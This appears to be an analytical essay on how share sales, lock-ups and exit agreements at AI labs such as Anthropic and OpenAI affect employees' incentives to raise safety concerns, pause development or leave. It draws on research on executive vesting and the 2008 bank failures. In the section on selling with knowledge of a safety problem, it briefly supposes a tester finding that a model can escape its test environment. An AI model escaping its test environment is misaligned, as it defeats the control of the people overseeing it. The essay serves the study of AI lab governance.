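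The founders' first big sale date, in May 2027 at the latest, could therefore matter more to them than the IPO sale did. They also have enough votes to influence almost any major company decision. SpaceX was stricter with Elon Musk, locking up his stake for 366 days with no early release, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

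A longer lock-up has mixed effects on safety, because it prolongs the founders' financial reasons to avoid both accidents and expensive pauses.

#### Safety decisions near the release dates

Anthropic's delay to its next model, announced on 30 November 2026, could last until shortly before staff can sell shares again. The six-week minimum ends on 11 January 2027, and the market strategist Michael Kramer, quoted by Financial Express, expects the annual results that month. Anthropic may therefore have to decide whether to resume training while its staff prepare for their largest sale so far.

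Staff who plan to sell have a reason to support a restart before the results if investors would welcome it, and to oppose one if investors would see it as reckless. The shares rose on the day Anthropic announced the delay, so it is unclear which reaction staff should expect. Decisions to launch a new model, publish worrying test results or disclose an accident could also fall near a share release date.

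The IPO may have affected the timing of the delay. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as saying that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic announced a delay of its own 11 days after trading began, so a sceptic could conclude that it waited until investors had paid for their shares.

Before the listing, Amodei told the head of JPMorgan Chase that Anthropic was "not super fussed" about when it went public (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). But bankers thought the company had reached the last suitable week before the US holidays (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). A major announcement that week could have pushed the IPO into 2027.

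Other explanations fit the same dates. The IPO and a private share sale on the same day left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, which made a delay easier to afford. Amodei said at the listing that the company's improved finances strengthened its "resolve to do the right thing". Safety advocates had also increased pressure on Anthropic with an open letter and protests that week, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The timing alone can't show which of these mattered. The company also had far more at stake in the IPO than any ordinary employee.

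#### Sales on a fixed schedule

After the release that follows the annual results, most Anthropic staff will have to sell through preset plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule that covers them. Companies usually require these only of top executives and some finance and legal staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. At most listed companies, other employees can sell in periods after quarterly results.

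An Anthropic employee can set up a plan only during a five-day period around those results. She then has to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and many staff have to wait 60, according to Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser quoted by Mint. If she set up a plan on 1 May with a 60-day wait, she could not sell under it before 30 June, so she would have to foresee bad news two months ahead to profit from selling before it.

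Greenip also says that the plans could let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, because staff can't immediately trade on what they hear. This could help safety considerably, because more people can object to a release if a company can tell its whole research staff about a worrying test result. IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划* adds that, according to Greenip, Anthropic encourages staff not to pay too much attention to daily price movements.

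The plans don't remove the sale-window effect, because an employee knows the dates of her own sales. If she has scheduled one large sale for 30 June, she still has a reason to want bad news to come out in July. A plan that sells a little each month gives her much less reason to care about any one date. The plans also begin only after two large releases in which staff could sell up to 45% of their holdings.

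### Selling with knowledge of a safety problem

US law forbids an employee to profit from some kinds of undisclosed safety information. If she knows something material about her company that the public doesn't, she generally may not sell its shares until the company discloses it. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

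Suppose a tester finds that a model can escape its test environment, and she believes this creates a 10% chance of an accident that would halve Anthropic's value. The expected loss is 5% of the company's value, or about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, and investors would surely want to know about the flaw. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be 0.05%, and a court might decide that the flaw was too minor to affect an investment.

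This test measures danger to investors rather than the public. A flaw with a small chance of causing thousands of deaths could be a serious safety problem without being clearly material. The law therefore does more to stop staff from selling before a costly accident than to stop them from ignoring risks that would fall mostly on people outside the company.

Staff at a lab may often know about safety doubts that the public doesn't. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could hurt its business, Boston 25 News reported. After such warnings, an employee would find it hard to argue that a serious failure of those measures was irrelevant to investors.

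A general warning that a safeguard could fail doesn't free her to sell, either, if she knows that it failed last week. In 2021, a US appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had presented a security risk as hypothetical when it had already discovered a privacy flaw.

#### What the law leaves open

An ordinary employee who finds a dangerous flaw and doesn't report it breaks no insider-trading rule as long as she doesn't sell shares or pass the information to someone who trades on it. Other laws or her contract may still require her to report the flaw.

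The law can give an evaluator another reason to treat an ambiguous test result as a fluke, because calling it serious may force her to cancel a $5 million share sale. She might sincerely believe the result is a fluke, though a court could later reject her reasoning.

An employee who sets up a preset sale plan in good faith, without material nonpublic information, can generally let its sales go ahead even if she later learns of a flaw. She still gets more money if the flaw stays secret until after her sale, even though she didn't choose the date because of it.

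The same law applies while a company is private, although the buyer may know more than investors on an exchange do. In a buyback the buyer is the company itself, so an employee who hides a flaw from her managers and then sells may be committing fraud. This gives her a legal reason to report the flaw before she sells, since she then isn't deceiving the company about it.

The company also has duties to its staff. In 2011, the SEC accused Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned drug company, of buying shares from employees at prices it knew were too low. A lab that bought back shares without revealing a major breakthrough could face a similar claim.

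Listed companies often stop staff from trading while they hold material secret information. A tester who reported a serious flaw just before Anthropic's annual results could therefore prevent thousands of colleagues from selling, even if the report had no effect on the share price. Some of them might need the money for a house or a tax bill. She would have a strong social reason to wait a few days, and her managers might have a similar reason to treat the flaw as minor. The company could shorten the ban by disclosing the problem quickly, but it might need to fix the flaw first so that hackers couldn't exploit it.

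## What happened in other firms when insiders could sell early

Two large studies found that chief executives of listed US companies tend to cut investment slightly when more of their own shares become free to sell. This is the best evidence that an approaching sale changes what a company does. The banks that collapsed in 2008 are examples of much worse outcomes, but economists have disagreed about whether cashing out before the collapse gave their executives a reason to take too much risk.

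### Investment cuts around a sale

A chief executive who privately expects a bad year may sell shares and also cut spending, without the sale causing the cut, so comparing executives who sell a lot of stock with those who sell little would be misleading. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, therefore studied when shares vested instead of when executives sold them. Executives at listed companies can usually sell shares once they vest, and vesting dates mostly follow from grants made years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect anything an executive has recently learned.

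The sample covered 26,724 quarters of chief executives' tenure at US listed companies between 2006 and 2010. An average of $785,000 of stock and options vested per quarter, but nothing vested in 62% of quarters. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, or 16% of the average. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company.

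Cutting research is a quick way to improve financial results, because companies usually record research as an expense immediately but see its benefits years later. In a 2005 survey that Edmans and colleagues cite, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target.

Companies were also more likely to issue good news about their earnings in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested, but no more likely to issue bad news. Positive announcements raised the share price by an average of 2.5% relative to the market. Chief executives sold an average of about $958,000 of stock in the 20 trading days after a positive announcement, so the rise was worth roughly $24,000 to them on average. That is a small reward for someone so well paid, but Edmans and colleagues point out that people have risked illegal insider trading for similar sums. They also cite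 a study in which chief executives moved company news into the months when their equity vested and away from the months on either side.

Some of the lost investment returned in the three quarters after the cuts, which suggests that companies had postponed worthwhile projects. The cuts might still have been good for shareholders if chief executives normally spend too much, but neither operating costs nor sales growth improved in those quarters, so there was no other sign that companies had become more efficient. The cuts were also smaller at companies where large investors, who have more reason to study long-run value, owned more of the stock.

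These findings don't prove that the cuts did harm, because Edmans and colleagues had data on how much companies invested but not on the quality of their projects. The later recovery in investment was also statistically weak on some of their measures.

#### When vesting periods suddenly disappeared

A change in US accounting rules allowed a cleaner test. From 2005, FAS 123-R made companies record stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years before. A company could avoid the charge on those old options by letting them vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78% at 723 companies that did so.

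The rule took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial year ended. Those with years ending between June and December had to comply first, so they were much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, while the others could wait until 2006. Most companies had chosen their financial year long before anyone proposed the rule, so Ladika and Sautner could compare otherwise similar companies whose chief executives became free to sell at different times.

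When companies sped up vesting, they cut research and capital spending by a total of $14 million at the median company. Soon afterwards, they reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose briefly. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

In a draft of the same paper, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found investment cuts only at companies that faced little competition, and mainly at those that few financial analysts followed. Shares in companies that had sped up vesting trailed the market by about 14% over two years, after adjusting for risk. This result is weaker evidence, because companies that chose to speed up vesting may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ladika and Sautner also estimated a cut of only about $3 million in the draft. That estimate covered only capital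 spending and used a different calculation, but the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the effect.

Some chief executives may have cared less about the long run because they were about to leave. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 767 companies that removed vesting periods because of the same rule. A chief executive who left could keep an extra $1.5 million of equity, and the voluntary departure rate rose from 6% to 19%. An executive who expects to leave within a year has little reason to pay for research that will benefit a successor, even if they don't plan to sell any shares.

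A shorter horizon may make executives more cautious. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2015 study that linked vesting equity to lower risk-taking, which makes sense if a gamble could go wrong before the executive has sold. The investment studies therefore show that an approaching sale can change decisions, but not that it makes a company take more risk.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

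In March 2008, the large Wall Street investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself to its rival JPMorgan for a very low price. Lehman Brothers, another large Wall Street investment bank, went bankrupt that September. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking, because the people in charge had lost fortunes. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, held 10.8 million shares that were worth $931 million at their peak and ended up worthless. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, got $61 million for shares once worth $963 million.

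In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up the money that the top five executives at each bank had already taken out. The figures exclude salaries and are in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
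| Net proceeds from share sales, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of equity left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total received, less starting holdings | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held their stock throughout those years lost most of their money, but nine of the ten executives came out ahead by this estimate. Each team had sold more shares before 2008 than it still held when its bank collapsed, and neither bank took back any bonuses.

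The two chief executives fared differently. Fuld received about $523 million from bonuses and share sales, $222 million more than his stake was worth in 2000. Cayne sold only about a third of his shares before 2008. He ended up with $388 million, $28 million more than his starting stake, and would probably have been richer if he had sold everything in 2000 and bought government bonds.

These executives came out ahead, but that does not show that taking risks paid off for them, because they might have earned as much or more by running the banks more cautiously. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that pay influenced any decision. They also accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since the executives still held so many shares they could have sold. They claim that regular selling gave the executives a reason to raise the share price now, even if doing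 so increased the chance of a disaster later.

Both banks already made executives wait, generally for five years, before they could sell the shares in an award. This wait strongly restricts a new recruit, but these executives had served for so long that they could sell the shares from an older award every year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise early if the share price passed certain levels, which it usually did within a year.

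### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Two banks are a small sample, and both had failed. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 US banks, many of which survived the crisis. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 as the dollars he would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. If large stakes make executives careful, banks whose chief executives had larger stakes should have done better in the crisis.

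Those banks did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis, and a return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or relied more on options did no worse than others.

More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging against a fall in the share price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares, about half their value, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

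The link between large stakes and bad results may exaggerate the harm that ownership did. Risky bets that paid off before 2006 would have raised a bank's share price, increasing both the dollar value of its chief executive's stake and how far the shares could later fall. The link was weaker when Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the percentage of the bank that each chief executive owned, which a high share price doesn't inflate. The study is therefore good evidence that large stakes failed to protect banks, but weaker evidence that they made things worse.

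### Why both accounts can be true

Fuld fits both studies because he took out hundreds of millions of dollars before 2008 and lost hundreds of millions on shares he had kept. Bebchuk and colleagues counted everything executives received from 2000 onwards. Fahlenbrach and Stulz started with what executives held at the end of 2006, so cash that a chief executive took out in 2003 doesn't reduce his losses in their study.

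An executive who loses a fortune when his firm collapses may still have had a reason to risk the collapse. Suppose a bank's chief executive sells some of his shares every year and keeps the rest. He must choose between a cautious strategy and a risky one that doubles the share price for seven years but may then destroy the bank.

| | Cautious strategy | Risky strategy, bank survives | Risky strategy, bank collapses |
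|---|---|---|---|
| From shares he sells along the way | $35 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| From shares he keeps to the end | $30 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Total | $65 million | $130 million | $70 million |
| Total if he had to keep every share | $65 million | $130 million | Nothing |

When he can sell shares along the way, the risky strategy pays him more even if the bank collapses. He would still lose $60 million on the shares he kept, and that loss, viewed alone, would suggest that he had every reason to be careful. If he had to keep every share, the risky strategy would pay him more on average only if the chance of collapse were below 50%.

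### What this implies for holding requirements

A holding requirement makes executives keep some of their shares for a set time. In the example, it gives the bank chief the same reason to avoid a collapse as a shareholder who never sells. This is the argument for the reforms that Bebchuk and colleagues discuss, one of which would let executives sell no more than about 10% of their holdings in any year. An executive who sold the maximum every year and received no new shares would still have 48% of the original stake after seven years.

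By comparison, Anthropic's lock-up lets staff other than the founders sell up to 45% of their holdings within a few months of the listing. Selling that much would take nearly six years under a 10% annual limit.

Another option is to make executives hold shares until they retire. Goldman Sachs required its executives to keep 75% of the shares it awarded them until then. Bebchuk and colleagues warn that this gives successful executives a reason to leave, since they can't sell those shares until they do. A lab that adopted such a rule might lose the experienced researchers whose judgement it most needs.

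Research on ordinary companies gives some support to holding requirements. According to Edmans and colleagues, a 2016 study found that shareholder proposals to increase long-term pay improved companies' long-run performance. But the bank evidence suggests two limits on what these rules can achieve.

First, they don't help when executives misjudge the danger. If the bank chief in the example thinks the chance of collapse is 1%, he will choose the risky strategy whether or not he can sell. Most of the chiefs Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied acted as though they thought their banks were safe. Making them keep more shares would have increased their losses but might not have changed their decisions.

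Second, a rule that aligns executives with shareholders doesn't align them with everyone else. A shareholder might accept a 40% chance of collapse for a chance to double his money, but depositors and taxpayers would not. Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe an argument from earlier research that shareholders can gain when a bank takes more risk because government deposit insurance covers part of the losses. Some theorists have therefore argued that executives' pay at heavily indebted banks should depend less on the share price.

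*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux 2011) presents a theoretical model in which long vesting periods can make a chief executive more short-sighted if the board might replace him before his options vest. He may chase quick results to keep his job, because he would lose the options if he were fired. A rule that only delays the sale of shares he has already earned avoids this problem, since he keeps them even if he is fired. Likewise, a longer vesting period gives a risk evaluator who fears dismissal more reason to stay quiet.

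### What carries over to AI labs

#### Who makes the decisions

All of these studies look at chief executives or other top officers of listed companies. Most lab staff can't cancel a research project, as a chief executive can. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four highest-paid executives below the chief executive at each bank, and found no link between their stakes and the bank's performance in the crisis. If the size of those executives' stakes made no visible difference, an ordinary engineer's stake is unlikely to sway a lab's biggest decisions.

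The evidence applies best to people like Anthropic's founders, who run the company and own large stakes in it. In the vesting study, $785,000 vested for a chief executive in an average quarter. The shares that Dario Amodei can first sell in 2027 could be worth thousands of times that. The effect on him won't be thousands of times larger, since he is also far richer than they were. Sam Altman says he owns no OpenAI shares, so he has no such sale ahead of him.

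The findings about news may be more relevant to lab staff below the executive level than those about investment. A tester can't cut a research budget, but she may have some control over when her managers learn about a flaw. Chief executives appear to have timed good news for gains of around $24,000, and a tester with $5 million of stock to sell could gain or lose far more than that.

#### What short-term behaviour would look like

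A lab's chief executive probably would not cut research spending before selling shares, even though the investment studies, taken literally, imply it. Investors value labs mainly for the profits they expect years from now, so an executive who wanted a higher share price would have more reason to show off a powerful new model than to save money by delaying one. If executives did cut research spending, AI development could slow, because training a new model is among a lab's largest research costs.

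Safety testing is a better match for the research that companies cut in these studies. It takes money and time now, its benefits may come years later, and outsiders can't easily judge whether a lab has done enough. Ladika and Sautner found no cuts in highly competitive industries, perhaps because a company that skimped on research there would quickly lose customers. Labs also compete intensely, but customers rarely notice gaps in safety testing, so competition may protect spending on better models but not on safety.

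Chief executives of listed companies sold at the market price, so they could benefit from a small rise in the share price, whereas the price in a tender offer is usually fixed. The studies are therefore a closer guide to Anthropic since its listing than to OpenAI.

#### How soon the losses arrive

The banks' losses came within a few years of the decisions that caused them, while most executives still held a lot of stock. Some AI accidents could happen just as quickly. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within ten days. An executive who had to hold shares for five years would lose money from an accident like that if investors treated it as serious.

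Other mistakes might take much longer to surface. In 2026, a lab might release the details of a training method that another group uses to build a dangerous model in 2038. By then, a researcher under a five-year rule could have sold every share she owned when she approved the release. Long-serving executives at Lehman and Bear Stearns could sell some stock every year despite a five-year rule, and someone who had been at a lab since 2019 could do the same.

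Delays may also do more harm at a lab than at the firms in these studies. A manufacturer that puts off buying a machine for six months may lose a few sales, while a lab that waits that long to fix a model that helps people attack computer networks could allow irreversible damage in the meantime.

#### Outcomes that leave no market

The financial crisis was severe, but stock markets kept operating and the US government was able to step in, putting rescue money into 54 of the 98 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's full sample. Researchers could later add up what each executive had lost because share prices were still available. Bank chiefs could also expect a failure to damage their reputations and careers.

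The studies of other firms are most useful for understanding accidents that a lab would survive and that come to light while the people responsible still own its shares. They can't show how people behave when they risk causing a catastrophe that kills most people, because no listed company has ever posed that risk. A holding requirement could not punish anyone after such a catastrophe, because there would be no share price, employer or court left.

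## Whether cash makes staff freer to object, leave or accept a pause

An employee with $10 million in the bank can risk her job more easily than a colleague whose $10 million is still in shares. Early sales might therefore help safety even though they reduce employees' financial incentive to prevent accidents. The argument is that people who have sold speak more freely, leave more often and accept a pause more readily, but the evidence for all three claims is thin. There is better evidence that a company can keep people quiet with money they are still waiting for, because OpenAI did this until 2024.

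### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The ban lasted for life, and staff broke the agreement if they even admitted it existed, according to the news site Vox's first report on the affair, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

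Staff had agreed in their joining papers to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or forfeit their units. The release that OpenAI later gave them also contained the ban on criticism, though a recruit could easily have taken "general release" to mean a routine promise not to sue.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign exit documents. One asked for another week and the other for two, to get legal advice, but the company resisted. It warned one that not signing "could impact your equity". Equity often made up most of OpenAI staff's expected earnings, and most of those who left signed.

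#### The threat to block sales

After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents that threatened to bar him from future tender offers rather than to cancel his units. The units had no public market, so he could have kept equity worth millions of dollars without ever being able to sell it. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

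The founding documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Altman signed these documents in April 2023. On 18 May 2024, he apologised for the threat to cancel equity and said he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that OpenAI had noticed it about a month earlier.

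Former employees also got worse terms when they were allowed to sell. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two of the offers, each former employee could sell only up to $2 million of units, while each current employee could sell up to $10 million. Under those limits, and if the price stayed the same, a former employee with $12 million of units would have needed six offers to sell them all, while a current employee would have needed two.

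Former staff who had joined a competitor had to sell through separate deals outside the tender offer. OpenAI said the law required it to give everyone in an offer the same information, including financial data it didn't want rivals' staff to see. It said it dealt with other former staff later to avoid delaying the sale for current employees. These are plausible reasons for separate sales, but they don't explain why former staff had a lower cap.

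#### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he would remain free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Cash from an earlier sale would have made that choice much easier. Ignoring tax, if he had already sold half the equity, refusing would have put 42.5% of the family's wealth at risk instead of 85%. Under logarithmic utility, the loss would have felt about 70% smaller.

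Kokotajlo refused anyway, so staff can dissent without a large payout. Cash also would not have removed the other things holding him back. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, and he wrote that media attention scared him a little.

OpenAI soon told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but he didn't know he would when he refused to sign.

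#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism in late May 2024 and changed its rules for share sales in June. The later changes in this table come from CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Earlier terms | Terms after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign the exit agreement | Could cost a person all their vested equity | OpenAI promises not to cancel vested equity |
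| Criticising the company | Banned for life | Allowed, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other |
| Cap for former staff | $2 million in at least two offers, against $10 million for current staff | Same cap as current staff |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate deals outside the tender offer | Same offer as other former staff |
| Forced sale of a former employee's equity at "fair market value" | Allowed at any time | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |
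| More shares on offer than buyers want | – | Current staff sell first |

The forced-sale clause had alarmed staff. They had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities when they received their units, and some feared that OpenAI could therefore take the units for nothing. The company said it had never done so.

The priority for current staff still gave them a financial reason to stay. Goldman reported that in SoftBank's December 2024 offer, former employees were sure of selling only $2 million each, a fifth of the cap. An eligible researcher with $10 million of units who resigned just before that sale might have had to keep $8 million of them until another offer. She would still have owned those units, so the threat was much milder than losing them.

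### Why the date of payment matters

Suppose a researcher has $1 million of savings and $12 million of vested equity, and expects to sell $10 million of the equity in a tender offer. If she criticises the company the day before she is paid and the company excludes her from the offer, she has $1 million of cash and shares she may be unable to sell for years. If she waits until the day after, she has $11 million of cash before tax, and the company can block the sale of only her remaining $2 million of shares.

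A share sale gives an employee a strong reason to stay quiet beforehand and much more freedom afterwards. OpenAI's staff had that reason to stay quiet during the board crisis of November 2023, when a tender offer was pending.

Frequent sales help her build up cash, but they also mean that the company could always exclude her from the next one. She would become less dependent with each payment, since even the first would probably cover her living costs for life.

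A listing removes most of this leverage over vested shares. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, a former employee can sell on the exchange without asking to join an offer. Until OpenAI lists, its former staff will still depend on sales the company arranges.

### Do people speak more freely after selling?

#### Former staff at OpenAI

In June 2024, current and former AI lab staff published an open letter about the industry's risks and lack of oversight. Four current OpenAI employees signed, all anonymously, along with seven former ones, at least five of whom gave their names (CNBC (2024)). This fits the idea that people speak more openly once their employer has less power over them. But OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism only weeks earlier, and former staff no longer had a job there to lose, so the difference could have been just as large if none of them had ever sold a share.

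More former employees spoke out after SoftBank's December 2024 purchase. In April 2025, twelve asked a court to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying its mission (Fortune (2025)). Nine former employees also joined a public appeal that month to stop OpenAI's proposed restructuring (Goldman (2025)). Some may have felt safer speaking out because they had sold shares, but it isn't publicly known who had, and the restructuring is a simpler explanation for the timing.

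#### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Many OpenAI and Anthropic staff had been able to sell shares in the previous year, so the letter might look like evidence that newly rich employees had become more willing to speak out.

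The letter is poor evidence that cash makes staff freer to object, because employees who signed it were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

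The share of staff who signed also differed between companies in a way that access to cash doesn't explain. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures that evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | How staff could sell shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | In the April 2026 tender offer, after 12 months' service |
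| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | In the October 2025 tender offer, after two years' service |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | On the stock exchange |

Google's staff can sell their shares most easily, yet they were the least willing of the three to sign, which suggests that easy selling wasn't the main reason for signing. Other differences between the companies could still hide a real effect of money, since Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and the letter may have reached more of its staff. The percentages are also rough, because LinkedIn's staff counts are imprecise.

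Some OpenAI employees may have signed the letter while they were waiting to be paid, because the August buyback had probably opened by the end of July. If so, the pending payout didn't stop hundreds of people from backing a letter that their company supported, though it might have stopped them from signing one that the company opposed.

About a quarter of the signatories (267 people) withheld their names from the public list, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). If people stayed anonymous mainly because they feared their employer, few should have done so on a letter that both companies endorsed. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity or trouble with a future employer, and extra cash may not ease those worries much.

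In their public comments, signatories wrote mostly about competition between labs and the need for international cooperation. There is no public record of which signatories had sold shares, so nobody outside the companies can compare sellers with colleagues who had kept all their shares.

#### Dissent by someone who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, went further than the letter in September 2026. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

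Whether Hubinger had sold any shares is unknown. An employer that tolerates criticism could explain his openness just as well as money could. A junior colleague with the same views but no reputation in the field might still have thought it safer to say nothing.

### Do people leave more often after selling?

#### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*). The company had completed a tender offer early that year. Some of these people may have waited for their money before they resigned, as we would expect if cash makes staff freer to leave.

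Those who left also had other reasons. Altman had returned after the board crisis, and in May OpenAI disbanded its team on long-term risks. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Without individual sale records, it is impossible to tell whether cash caused any of the departures or only affected their timing.

#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

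Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and his first equity would have vested after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His case is clear evidence that someone can leave over safety without first cashing out at the company they are leaving.

He may still have had a financial cushion, because he kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. In his resignation post, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said he had spent three years at the two companies. That may have been long enough to qualify for one of OpenAI's sales, but there is no public record of whether he sold any shares. His OpenAI stake also left him with a financial interest in AI. He could have gained if customers had left Anthropic for OpenAI, though he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

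How much he sacrificed is also unknown. If his grant vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have secured only an eighth of it. He would still have lost the rest if he had resigned then, as would any employee who left that early.

Reports about Coxon contain the most direct claim that safety researchers sell before they leave. Mills wrote that people who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Someone can leave with millions of dollars of vested shares without having sold any. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* claimed that most of them had cashed out first, but cited no sales data.

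#### Departures after a listing

Studies of other companies give better evidence that people leave when equity stops tying them to their jobs. Chief executives, for example, became much more likely to leave after US companies removed the vesting periods on their equity. They could then leave without losing equity they hadn't yet sold, so vesting may give people some of the freedom to leave even before they sell.

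In a 2015 paper, the economist Shai Bernstein studied inventors at companies that filed for an IPO in the United States, comparing companies that went public with those that withdrew and stayed private. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, which could bias the comparison, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each company filed to help isolate the effect of going public. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

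Going public led skilled inventors to leave, and those who stayed produced less valuable patents than before. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside.

These departures fit the claim that money makes people freer to leave, but a listing changes more than staff wealth. Managers who answer to the stock market may prefer commercially safer projects, and an inventor who dislikes the new priorities might leave without having sold a share. Bernstein's results therefore don't isolate the effect of cash, and they don't show whether an AI lab's most cautious researchers would leave before its most ambitious engineers.

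Anthropic has been listed for too short a time to provide much evidence, and most of its employees' shares are still locked up. Many departures soon after the share release that follows the annual results would fit Bernstein's findings, especially if long-serving staff left at a higher rate than recent recruits with little vested equity.

### Do people accept a pause more readily after selling?

Selling shares makes a pause cheaper for an employee who wants one for reasons other than money. Let *M* be the most she would pay from her own pocket to make the pause happen, because she fears for her life or for other people's. She supports the pause if:

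*M > (c − q × L) × (1 − f) × S*

As before, *S* is her stake, *f* is the fraction she sells, *c* is the fraction of the company's value that the pause costs, and *q × L* is the fraction it saves on average by making an accident less likely. Her influence over the decision doesn't appear because it scales both sides equally.

Suppose an employee holds a $40 million stake, and a pause would cut the company's value by 20% but remove a 1% chance of an accident that would halve it. The pause would cost her $8 million, less the $200,000 that avoiding the risk is worth to her shares, so she supports it only if she would pay more than $7.8 million for it. After she sells three quarters of her shares, that threshold falls to $1.95 million. If she would pay $3 million, she opposes the pause before the sale and supports it afterward.

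The sale has this effect only because she already cares about something besides her wealth. If *M* were zero, she would oppose the pause both before and after selling.

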